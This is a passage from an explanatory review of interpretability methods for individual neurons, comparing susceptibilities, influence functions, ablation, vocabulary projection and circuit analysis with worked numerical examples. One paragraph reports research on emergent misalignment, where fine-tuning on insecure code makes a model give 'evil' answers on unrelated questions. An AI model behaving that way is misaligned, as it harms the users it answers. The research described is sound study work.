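The researchers generate these versions with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts from the trained weights and takes many small steps. Each step follows the gradient towards lower loss, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards their trained values. The researchers record the losses after each step and calculate the covariance from them, so they don't need the Hessian.

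Suppose we sample three versions of a component and measure its effect on two possible next tokens after *She poured milk*.

| Version | Rise in average loss | Loss on *into* minus average loss | Loss on *over* minus average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

For *into*, the two quantities rise together, with a covariance of about 0.013, so χ is −0.013. Changes that damage the component also make *into* harder to predict, which suggests that the component helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". For *over*, χ is +0.013 because damaging the component makes *over* easier to predict, which they call "suppression". In practice, they first subtract each component's average over many tokens, so the sign is relative to that average.

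In this framework, replacing φ with the loss on a test text gives a Bayesian influence function, which estimates how a new training text would affect that loss. But a token's susceptibility doesn't show that the model encountered the text in training, because researchers calculate it from the finished weights and can do so even for text written after training ended.

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers, 16 attention heads and no MLPs. They arranged the susceptibilities in a table, with a row for each token in context and a column for each head, and looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern was nearly the same for all heads and accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The second largest separated the heads known to take part in induction from the rest. The same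 separation appeared in three more models trained from different random seeds.

The susceptibilities depended on context as well as on the token. In scientific papers, one head had positive susceptibilities for *to* as an ordinary word and negative ones for *to* in LaTeX commands. Susceptibilities also correlated only weakly with the change in loss after ablation, so the two methods provide different information.

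"Suppression" here doesn't mean a component directly lowers a token's logit. Baker and colleagues compared each head's average susceptibility for a token with the average direct effect of the head's output dimensions on that token's logit, and found almost no relationship. Vocabulary projection and susceptibilities could therefore give opposite results about whether a component promotes or suppresses a token without either calculation being wrong.

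Other studies have tracked the same quantities during training and used them to change how training proceeds. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found that different types of token had similar susceptibilities until about step 900, then separated rapidly over the next 8,000 steps. They could see the induction heads forming as repeated sequences separated. This analysis needs checkpoints, but not a record of each text's contribution.

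Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, turned the calculation around. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the training data changes the measured properties of the components by dμ = χ dh. To find the data for a desired change, they used

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that comes closest to the target. Giving more weight to the tokens most closely associated with the induction heads made these heads form earlier, and giving those tokens less weight delayed or prevented their formation. As with the experiments by Chen and colleagues, changing the data provides causal evidence that the scores have something to do with training.

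Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, studied Pythia-14M, which has MLPs, but still calculated susceptibilities only for attention heads. They grouped 780,000 tokens in context by their susceptibilities and found 510 interpretable clusters, such as exponents in mathematics and the first words of sentences. Half of these clusters matched a sparse autoencoder feature in Pythia-70M.

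A search found no work measuring susceptibilities for single MLP neurons. The definition allows them, since a component can be any subset of a model's weights, but each component needs its own set of samples. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 on all 384 attention heads of Pythia-1.4B at one checkpoint, or $13 per head. At the same price per neuron, the model's 196,608 MLP neurons would cost about $2.6 million. Changing a single neuron's weights would probably also have little effect on the average loss, making the covariance harder to estimate.

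### Influential examples and important neurons

In *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024), Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein compared two ways of explaining a prediction. Instance attribution finds the training examples that influenced it, and neuron attribution finds the neurons that contributed to it. They fine-tuned three models with 125 to 560 million parameters for fact-checking, multiple-choice questions and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

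For instance attribution, they used influence functions and a simpler method that takes the dot product of the training and test examples' gradients. For neuron attribution, they used integrated gradients on the activations of MLP neurons. Because one approach returns examples and the other returns neurons, they converted the results in both directions:

- To get examples from neurons, they looked for training examples with the same important neurons as the test example, giving more weight to neurons high on the training example's list.
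- To get neurons from examples, they took the most influential training examples and found the most important neuron for each.

The examples chosen by the two instance methods overlapped by more than 80 per cent. But when Yu and colleagues compared each method's top 10 per cent of examples, fewer than 20 per cent of those chosen through shared neurons were also chosen by the instance methods. The lists of neurons were more alike, since neuron attribution found most of the neurons identified through the influential examples, as well as many others. Some of this agreement arises because the researchers applied the same neuron attribution method to the influential examples.

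They then tested whether the neurons mattered to the prediction. In one test, they set the 100 highest-ranked neurons to zero and counted how many predictions stayed the same, so a lower figure means the neurons mattered more. The results for fact-checking were as follows.

| Model | Neuron attribution | Neurons from influential examples | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 67.8% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
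| Pythia-410m | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| BLOOM-560m | 68.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |

Neuron attribution found neurons that mattered in two of the three models. The effect in those models was smaller on natural language inference, where about 5 per cent of predictions changed. No method changed even 1 per cent of predictions on the multiple-choice questions.

The opposite test kept only the top-ranked neuron active and set the others to zero. For fact-checking with OPT-125m, 88 per cent of predictions stayed the same, compared with 87 per cent when a random neuron was kept instead, so the test reveals little about the top-ranked neuron. Yu and colleagues suggest that the attention layers preserved most of the predictions.

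New models fine-tuned on only the highest-ranked training examples generally did worse than models fine-tuned on the same number of random examples. One likely reason is that the highest-ranked examples lacked variety. For natural language inference with BLOOM-560m, the ten most influential examples for each test case came from only 30 different training examples across all test cases, compared with 1,776 for the neuron-based method. A poor training set can still contain the examples that influenced one prediction, so this comparison is a better measure of how useful the examples are as a group than of whether the method identified the right ones.

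The comparison is also limited because Yu and colleagues, to save computation, calculated influence only from the gradients of the final classification layer. This left out the neurons' own weights, so the small overlap doesn't show that a method that uses those weights, such as Chen and colleagues' method, would also choose different examples.

### From neurons to features

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, applied influence functions to directions in a model's activation space. A direction can come from a sparse autoencoder or from a simple classifier for a trait such as flattery. They replaced the test loss with the activation along that direction, because influence scores based on a single test text are often higher for training examples that share its wording rather than its meaning.

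They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They removed the training examples with the highest scores, fine-tuned the model again, and measured how "evil" its answers were. On all four datasets with Qwen2.5-7B, this worked better than removing examples chosen by ordinary influence functions.

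Kowal and colleagues also derived two much faster approximations by leaving out the Hessian and simplifying the remaining terms:

projection difference = v · (a_training − a_own)

vector filter = v · a_training

Here a_training is the model's activation on the response in the training data, and a_own is its activation on the response the model would have written itself. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter.

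The vector filter ranks training texts by how strongly they activate the direction v. If v were a single neuron's direction, the filter would list that neuron's top-activating training examples. An influence calculation can therefore become an activation-based method when simplified enough. The simplified version no longer accounts for the model's error, so, as Kowal and colleagues point out, it can give a high score to a response the model would have written anyway, even though training on that response would change little.

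Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied how fine-tuning examples change the relationship between features and behaviour. They used a regression on 75 sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with one weight per feature, to predict the log-probability that the model would begin its response with "I can't". For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they took a single training step and estimated how the regression weights would change.

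They separated this change into two parts. An example can change how strongly the features activate on the evaluation prompts, or it can change the probability of refusal even where the activations stay the same. A score based only on activations would miss the second effect.

The analysis also identified examples that mainly affected features other than the intended ones. Fine-tuning without them improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over using all the examples. But the regression was only a rough model of refusal. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, its predictions of whether the model would refuse were 69.6 per cent accurate, compared with 68.0 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, the gain over guessing was larger, with 63.9 per cent accuracy compared with 50 per cent.

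## Why do the methods name different tokens for the same neuron?

Much of the disagreement comes from the arithmetic of a single neuron, and it can arise even when every method works correctly.

### One neuron in two contexts

The following example is invented. Suppose *war* has one serious competitor for the next token, and the margin m is the logit of *war* minus the logit of that competitor. The probability of *war* is then

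p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−m)

A neuron adds 0.4 to the margin per unit of activation. After *civil*, its activation is 3.0 and the margin is 3.5. After *the*, in a passage about a battle, its activation is 0.5 and the margin is 0.1. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the margin to 2.3 after *civil* and to −0.1 after *the*.

If the next word is *war*, a training step changes the neuron's output weights in proportion to a(1 − p), the activation multiplied by the total probability the model assigned to all other words.

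| Measure | After *civil* | After *the* |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Probability of *war* with the neuron | 0.971 | 0.525 |
| Probability of *war* without the neuron | 0.909 | 0.475 |
| Fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| Change of top prediction | No | Yes |
| Rise in loss if *war* is correct | 0.066 | 0.100 |
| Training update a(1 − p) if *war* is correct | 0.088 | 0.238 |

*Civil* ranks far ahead by activation, so a list of top-activating examples might contain nothing else. It also ranks ahead by the fall in probability, but only slightly. Someone counting changed predictions would find only the one after *the*. *The* ranks first by both the loss and the training update, and the update is 2.7 times as large there as at *civil*.

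The update also depends on which word comes next. If the competitor after *civil* is *engineering* and that is the correct word, the size of the update is a · p, or 2.91. A text about civil engineering would then change the output weights 33 times as much as a text about a civil war, and would make *war* less likely. A record of training could therefore link this neuron mainly to texts in which *war* never occurs.

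### The activating token and the promoted token

A neuron that responds to one word will often promote a different one, because a language model predicts the next token. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found clear cases of this in Meta's OPT models. They looked for neurons that detect one to five particular tokens. Each neuron had to activate at least 95 per cent of the time when one of its tokens occurred, and those tokens had to account for at least 95 per cent of its activations.

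The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 such neurons. One detects *title* and its variants, and its vocabulary projection ranks *holder* and *holders* highest. Another detects *weather* and promotes *patterns* and *conditions*. For the first neuron, an activation-based explanation would name *title* and a projection would name *holder*, and both would be correct.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method in which a language model combines such lists into one description. In one example from the prompt, the important input tokens are *on* and *pada*, an Indonesian word for "on", the promoted token is *behalf*, and the suppressed tokens are *on* and *in*.

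The token that a display highlights may not be the one that activates the neuron. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a neuron that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, so the highlighted token is whatever follows the comma. The researchers found more such neurons by shifting the labels in their tests by one position. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron that promotes *review* and is most active in contexts such as the line break after the description of an e-book. Another neuron they found promotes *there* and is most active on the phrase *here or*.

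Voita and colleagues found neurons whose activity depends on a token's position in the text, regardless of what the token is. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten of these neurons together cover every possible position. A researcher would learn very little from the tokens on which such a neuron is active unless the display also showed their positions.

### Settled predictions and close calls

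A neuron can be highly active and still make little difference because the model is already almost certain. In the invented example, a small change in the neuron's activation changes the probability of *war* by about

0.4 · p(1 − p) · change in activation

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.03 when p is 0.971. If the margin after *civil* were 10 instead of 3.5, removing the neuron would still lower the margin by 1.2, but it would lower the probability by only about 0.0001. The neuron's contribution would therefore be substantial when measured in logits and almost zero when measured in probabilities.

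A search found no study that documents this for a single neuron by reporting its activation, the margin and the effect of ablation at the same positions. The formula implies that this happens to some extent, but it isn't clear how much of the disagreement between methods it explains.

The opposite case, in which a weak activation decides between nearly tied tokens, is also undocumented. The closest example is the "war" neuron in *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*. Removing it often changed the top prediction, although it did not stand out in the post's activation rankings. But the post doesn't report the margins between the top tokens, and the neuron might have been strongly active where the prediction changed.

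The proportion of changed predictions is also a poor measure of effect size. Ablating this neuron changed all seven of the predictions involving *kakapo*, a species of parrot, but just over half of those involving *war*. This doesn't show that the neuron affects the logit of *kakapo* more, because the top tokens' logits may have been closer together in the *kakapo* predictions.

### Neurons that suppress tokens

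An activation-based explanation can name a token that the neuron makes less likely. In more than 80 per cent of OPT's token-detecting neurons, the output weights point away from the tokens that activate the neuron. The "title" neuron, for example, promotes *holder* and suppresses *title*. Voita and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream's change from a representation of the current token to a prediction of the next one. These neurons help to remove the current token along the way. Earlier researchers had looked only at the tokens that the output weights promote most, so they missed the suppressed ones.

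Looking at the token after the activating one can be misleading too. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes neurons that suppress a group of related tokens, such as years from 1700 to 2050, yet are active far more often when the next token belongs to that group. The researchers suggest that these neurons are active when such a token is plausible but uncertain.

Suppose the next token is a year at 2 per cent of all positions, but at 40 per cent of the positions where one of these neurons is active. The neuron's activation is then good evidence that a year is coming. If the model would otherwise give years a probability of 50 per cent at those positions, the neuron can improve the predictions by lowering this to 40 per cent. Its activation is therefore positively correlated with years even though it lowers their probability.

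The same models also contain neurons that promote years. The researchers suggest that the model combines many slightly inaccurate neurons of both kinds into a better estimate. In GPT-2 Medium, neurons that promote groups of tokens become more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons become much more common at the very end. The results were largely the same in five Pythia models.

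Some gated neurons promote a token on some inputs and suppress it on others. Gerstner and Schütze describe one that promotes the token *when* if its activation is negative and suppresses it if its activation is positive. A list of the neuron's highest activations would include only cases of suppression.

### Constant activations

A neuron that is always active by about the same amount works like a bias, since a bias is just a weight on an input that never changes:

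w · x + b = (w, b) · (x, 1)

The clearest documented cases are the always-active neurons that Arora and colleagues removed from their analysis of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zero ablation makes such a neuron look important on every token, but its top-activating examples show only the tokens where its large, steady activation happened to be slightly higher.

Networks seem to develop constants of this kind without being designed to. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that trained transformers carry a constant mean in the residual stream, which gated neurons use as a threshold. OPT uses explicit bias parameters instead, but most of the model families in the study do not. The paper also cites Sun and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 models given explicit biases in their attention layers no longer developed the extremely large, nearly constant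 activations that are otherwise common. These results concern directions in the residual stream, so they don't show how many individual neurons act as biases.

### Effects that pass through later layers

The direct effect of a neuron can also be nearly constant while its indirect effect varies from input to input. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied a case like this. CLIP's image encoder divides an image into patches and reads its result from one additional position. The direct effect of its MLP layers on the result is close to constant, so the researchers calculated what later attention heads carry from each neuron to that position:

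second-order effect = Σ (activation × attention weight) · (P W w_out)

The sum runs over all positions and all later attention heads. W is the matrix that a head applies to its input, and P converts the result into CLIP's output space. The first bracket depends on the image, and the second contains only weights.

When they replaced these second-order effects with their averages for all the neurons in layer 9, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6 per cent. It fell only to 52.3 per cent when they replaced the neurons' activations with averages and let later layers respond. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the change. Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images.

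A neuron's direct and indirect effects can involve different tokens. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) describes neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia-70M, which is active on German text. Its output weights directly promote common German tokens and have almost no effect on common English ones. Indirectly, it enables neurons in later layers to recognise and continue particular German sequences of three tokens.

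To separate the neuron's direct and indirect effects, the researchers ran the model normally and saved the activations of the layers after the neuron. They then ablated the neuron by setting it to its average on English text, but restored the saved activations, which left only the direct effect. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the neuron intact and gave the later layers the activations from a run in which it had been ablated.

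Ablating the neuron raised the loss on German text by more than 10 per cent. On 189 sequences chosen because they depended strongly on the neuron, the loss more than doubled, and the increase came from the indirect effect. Top-activating examples would therefore suggest German text in general, and vocabulary projection would suggest common German words. Measuring the total effect would also reveal the endings of particular sequences, which the other two methods would not single out.

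Other neurons act on later components without promoting any meaningful group of tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes neuron 3594 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium, which makes an attention head in the next layer attend more to the marker at the start of the text. The median head in this model reads about 19 times less from the marker than from an average token, so attending to the marker almost switches a head off. The neuron's effect on predictions depends on what the head would otherwise have contributed, which can't be determined from the neuron's own projection. The entropy neurons in the last layer also act indirectly, through the final normalisation.

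### Roles that change during training

A neuron may still respond to something that it helped the network with only early in training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found evidence of this in ResNet-50. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

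Here μ_max is the unit's highest average activation on any one class, and μ_rest is its average activation on all the other classes. For example, averages of 6 and 2 give a selectivity of 0.5.

In the early and intermediate layers, average selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then fell quickly over the next few passes. Removing the most selective units did more damage during this period than later in training, although the pattern was less clear in one group of layers.

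The researchers also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. Applying the penalty from the start made the final network much less accurate, while applying it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. They conclude that the selective units in the finished network are remnants of early training. However, removing randomly chosen units from these layers did more damage at every stage than removing selective units, so the selective units were never the most important.

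Top-activating images would still identify the class that such a unit responds to most strongly. Ablating the unit would hardly affect the finished network's performance, and a record of training might show that images of that class had once changed the unit's weights a lot.

Quirke and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in Pythia-70M. 229 neurons distinguished German from English text well at some point in training, but most soon lost this ability. Ablating most of the 229 had no noticeable effect on the loss, so it is unclear whether they were ever useful.

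Neuron 669 developed in the opposite way. It already detected German at checkpoint 13, but ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4 per cent at checkpoint 20 and by more than 10 per cent at checkpoint 100. An activation-based description would have stayed much the same while the neuron's effect grew 25-fold.

The effect of a training example can also depend on the stage of training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small linear network to predict the properties of animals and plants. At first, the example *dog* helped the network learn about *sparrow*, because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to distinguish mammals from birds, *dog* made *sparrow* harder to learn.

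Retraining the network without *dog* confirmed this. Leaving out examples for short periods also had the largest effect at the stage where the influence estimates had peaked. The experiment shows that two ways of tracing training data can disagree simply because they use different checkpoints, though it did not examine individual neurons.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the tokens that activate a unit are also the ones it promotes. They studied sparse autoencoder features, not neurons, and took 100 at random from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They calculated two scores for each feature from the top 20 tokens in its vocabulary projection.

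The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on the list. The output score requires an intervention. The researchers strongly amplified the feature while the model processed the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found which token on the list then ranked highest among the possible next tokens. If this token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is approximately

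output score ≈ (1 − r ÷ V) · p

The full definition subtracts the same quantity without the amplification.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the network, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. A feature for *primary* in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat *school*, as if the previous word had been *primary*. A feature for *hair* in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

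The definitions explain part of this separation. Both scores use the same list of tokens, so a feature can score high on both only if it promotes the tokens that activate it. OPT's "title" neuron has an unusually clear trigger, but its input score would be near zero because *title* is at the bottom of its projection. The *primary* feature has an effect on *school* that its output score doesn't reflect. Even features with high scores on both often promoted a related word. For example, amplifying a feature with *contact* at the top of its list produced *lenses*.

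The output score was useful for steering, which means changing a model's activations to move its text towards a chosen concept. Without selection, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to 1.1 to 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Keeping all the features from later layers gave only about 0.8, so the score adds information beyond the layer. But the output score and this measure of success use the same tokens, so they would tend to agree.

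A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark that also rates whether the text is fluent and follows instructions. Arad and colleagues say filtering improved scores by a factor of two to three. Their best scores were 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original AxBench study. However, their own run without filtering scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering improved on that run by factors of 1.9 and 1.2.

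Later work on steering supports the same conclusion. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features only by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour gives suboptimal results. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discards any feature that barely changes the model's output when amplified.

The distinction between detecting and promoting also applies to neurons, with roughly the same order of layers. In GPT-2 Medium, most neurons that respond to a single word are in the first two layers, while those that promote a group of tokens are mainly in the second half. The improvement in steering may not be as large for neurons. Arad and colleagues tested only residual-stream features in one family of models, and they consider individual neurons poor targets for steering because most are polysemantic.

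Groups of neurons may be better targets than single neurons. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes steering with 100 neurons chosen by multiplying the difference in their activations between two prompts by the gradient. Steering with these neurons shifted a logit by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons, and changed the model's prediction. The comparison doesn't include neurons chosen by activation alone, so it doesn't show how much the gradient contributed.

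### Real conflicts

Two explanations conflict only if they imply different results for the same measurement. "Active on *title*" describes a neuron's input and "promotes *holder*" describes its output, so they don't conflict. Gur-Arieh and colleagues thought the input and output descriptions of a few features seemed unrelated, but these may not conflict either, since they had all passed both tests.

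In the invented example, the measures rank the two contexts differently, but the neuron has the same effect per unit of activation in both. Removing it changes the margin by 1.2 after *civil* and by 0.2 after *the*, and dividing each change by the neuron's activation gives 0.4.

The claim that a neuron is active only on questions about songs conflicts with the claim that it is active only on historical events. At least one of them must be wrong, and testing the neuron on new text can show which. A projection that shows a neuron lowering *war* also conflicts with an ablation in which removing the neuron lowers *war*, if both are meant to describe the neuron's total effect. If the projection describes only the direct effect, both can be right, because later layers may reverse that effect. Measuring the direct and total effects separately, as Quirke and colleagues did, would show whether they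 do.

### Which test decides

The right test depends on what an explanation claims, and not on how someone found it.

| Question | Deciding test | Evidence against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the neuron? | Predict its activation on new inputs | It is inactive on inputs that fit, or active on inputs that don't |
| What does the neuron do? | Change its activation and measure the output | The output doesn't change as predicted |
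| What formed the neuron? | Train again with different data | The neuron develops in the same way |

A description derived entirely from a neuron's weights may still be a claim about what activates it. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* splits the gate weights of a neuron in Gemma-2-2B-it into several parts, including one for words about time, one for negation and one for programming graphical interfaces. To test each description, the researchers had a language model write 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 neutral ones, and checked whether the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the first group. This test can confirm that a description captures something that activates the neuron, but it can't show that the descriptions together cover everything that does.

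The intervention used to test a claim about what a neuron does has to match the claim. Mean ablation is more suitable than zero ablation for testing whether a neuron carries information about a particular sentence. If a neuron suppresses *war*, removing the neuron should raise the logit of *war*, and increasing the neuron's activation should lower that logit.

Recorded weight changes and influence scores can suggest which texts formed a neuron, but testing this requires new training. Chen and colleagues ran such tests for attention heads by removing or repeating influential texts. They also had a language model identify patterns in those texts and write code to generate synthetic data with the same patterns. Adding this data made induction heads form faster in models of several sizes. This is a stronger test of the explanation than repeating the original texts, because it shows that the patterns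 are enough to speed up the heads' formation.

A search found no experiment that retrained a model to test what had formed a single MLP neuron. One difficulty is finding the same neuron after retraining. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1,253 of one model's 98,304 neurons had clear counterparts in the others. A retraining experiment would therefore need to start from the same seed or checkpoint. It would also need control runs with random changes to the data, to measure how much the neuron varies anyway.

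The neuron for *when* in OLMo-7B promotes *when* if its activation is negative. Many of its largest negative activations are on *at* in places where one would expect *at once*. Gerstner and Schütze found the odd phrase *at when* on a web page that seems to be a machine-generated paraphrase, probably because *when* and *once* can be synonyms in other contexts. They suspect that the model saw similar text in training. Removing such paraphrases from the training data and retraining the model would show whether they caused this behaviour.

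## Is a single neuron the right unit to explain?

Most of the methods described so far explain one neuron at a time. Superposition puts this approach in doubt, because a neuron may have no separate role to describe. Suppose a layer has three neurons and represents each of three topics with a different pair of them. Pouring activates neurons 1 and 2, dairy farming activates neurons 2 and 3, and coffee activates neurons 1 and 3.

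The description "pouring or dairy farming" would predict neuron 2's activation perfectly. But it would not show that the layer can tell the two topics apart, which is clear only from neurons 1 and 3. Other kinds of evidence about neuron 2 wouldn't show this either. Its output weights would promote tokens for both topics, zero ablation would weaken predictions about both, and training texts on either topic would have changed its weights. The natural units in this layer are directions that combine neurons, such as (1, 1, 0) for pouring.

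### Neurons compared with other directions

Each neuron is one axis of its layer's activation space. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) compared these axes with other directions by randomly rotating the activations of one layer of AlexNet. A rotation doesn't have to change what the network computes, because the next layer can undo it. But the larger the rotation, the fewer distinct visual concepts matched individual units. Neurons in this layer were therefore easier to interpret than random directions, as one would expect if the nonlinearity makes them special.

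Random directions are a weak baseline, though. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares AlexNet's neurons with principal components, which are directions fitted to the network's activations. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. If two neurons always have equal activations, the first component, (1, 1), captures all of their variation, while either neuron alone captures half.

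Dey and colleagues found that 42 principal components account for 80 per cent of the variation in activations in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, whereas accounting for the same share takes 2,782 neurons. Principal components are by definition the directions that capture the most variation, so they always capture at least as much as the same number of neurons. But the size of the gap shows how strongly the neurons' activations depend on one another.

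Activations can vary a lot along a direction without affecting the output, so the researchers also removed components and neurons cumulatively, starting with those that varied most. In most layers, removing components lowered accuracy faster than removing neurons. This is also partly expected, since each of the top components carries more of the variation than any neuron.

Dey and colleagues then showed 22 people two rows of images for each component or neuron. One row was in order of increasing activation and the other was shuffled, and participants had to pick the ordered one. On average, they were more accurate with components than with neurons in every layer.

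Principal components have a drawback of their own. They must be perpendicular, so they couldn't recover the three topics in the example above, whose directions overlap. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used a method without this restriction, non-negative matrix factorisation:

A ≈ Z Dᵀ, with no negative entries in Z or D

Each row of A contains a layer's activations for one input, each column of D is a learned direction, and Z gives the amount of each direction in each input. In the three-neuron layer, a text about both pouring and dairy farming might have activations (1, 2, 1). The method could split this into (1, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 1), separating the topics that neuron 2 mixes.

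In three experiments, 481 people judged units from the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting images, and participants chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. They did better with learned directions than with neurons, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers.

The choice of unit also affected which network seemed easier to understand. Colin and colleagues measured how closely each learned direction d matched a single neuron:

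alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁ ÷ ‖d‖₂) ÷ (√p − 1)

Here p is the number of neurons, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The result is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for an even mixture of all neurons. For (1, 1, 0), it is about 0.43. ResNet50's directions combined more neurons than VGG16's. Comparing the learned directions showed that ResNet50 was the more interpretable network, a difference that was hidden when only individual neurons were compared.

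The experiments tested whether people could recognise a pattern in a unit's most activating images, not whether the learned directions have a consistent meaning at lower activations. They also used image models. For language models, Colin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, which found sparse autoencoder features much more interpretable than neurons, but a single author rated all 162 units in that study.

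### Small circuits of neurons

Neurons might still be useful units if each behaviour of a language model depended on only a few of them. A circuit is a set of units that accounts for a behaviour. Many researchers had assumed that circuits of neurons would be too large to study, and had trained sparse autoencoders to find better units. Arora and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

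Their main test used incomplete sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be *does* and not *do*. Let m be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one. The researchers calculated two scores for a circuit C:

faithfulness = (m with only C intact − m₀) ÷ (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only C ablated − m₀) ÷ (m of the full model − m₀)

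Here m₀ is the value of m after mean ablation of every unit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it preserves the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because ablating it removes the behaviour entirely. Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with every unit ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit intact and 1.4 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 3.6 ÷ 4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1.

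Two changes made the neuron circuits small. One was to build the circuits from neurons' activations instead of the MLP's output. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used the coordinates of that output, which are not neurons in the sense used here. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons, and the down-projection, the matrix of their output weights, maps their activations to 4,096 output coordinates. A single active neuron typically changes nearly all of these coordinates, so a circuit might need thousands of them to capture the effect of one neuron. Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs.

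The other change was to select neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients. This closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and the circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier was nearly perfect on both faithfulness and completeness. Experiments with two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

Neurons also have the practical advantage of requiring no additional training and leaving no reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder only approximates a model's activations, so Arora and colleagues had to allow the leftover error as an extra unit in the autoencoder circuits. They suggest that model design may be making neurons more suitable as units, since gated neurons may let a layer hold more features without losing sparsity.

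But a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable. A neuron may have several roles, and subject-verb agreement in simple sentences may use only one of them, so the neuron could matter in this test and still have no simple description. The number of neurons in a circuit also doesn't show what each one contributes.

Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their automatic tracing returned 257 neurons for the task of naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked out 23 whose existing descriptions seemed especially meaningful, sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a constant. The model's top answer changed in line with the group's supposed role for five of the groups, but did not change for the "state"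 group. These results support the descriptions of most of the groups, but the interventions did not test the descriptions of the other 234 neurons.

### Several channels in one neuron

One can also keep the neuron as the unit but describe its parts separately. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weight vector into "vocabulary channels", ideally with one concept each. ROTATE finds these channels without using any text.

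The method relies on the shape of a vector's vocabulary projection. A vector that represents one clear concept should have large values for a few related tokens and values near zero for the rest. Kurtosis measures this:

kurtosis = average of ((z_t − μ) ÷ σ)⁴

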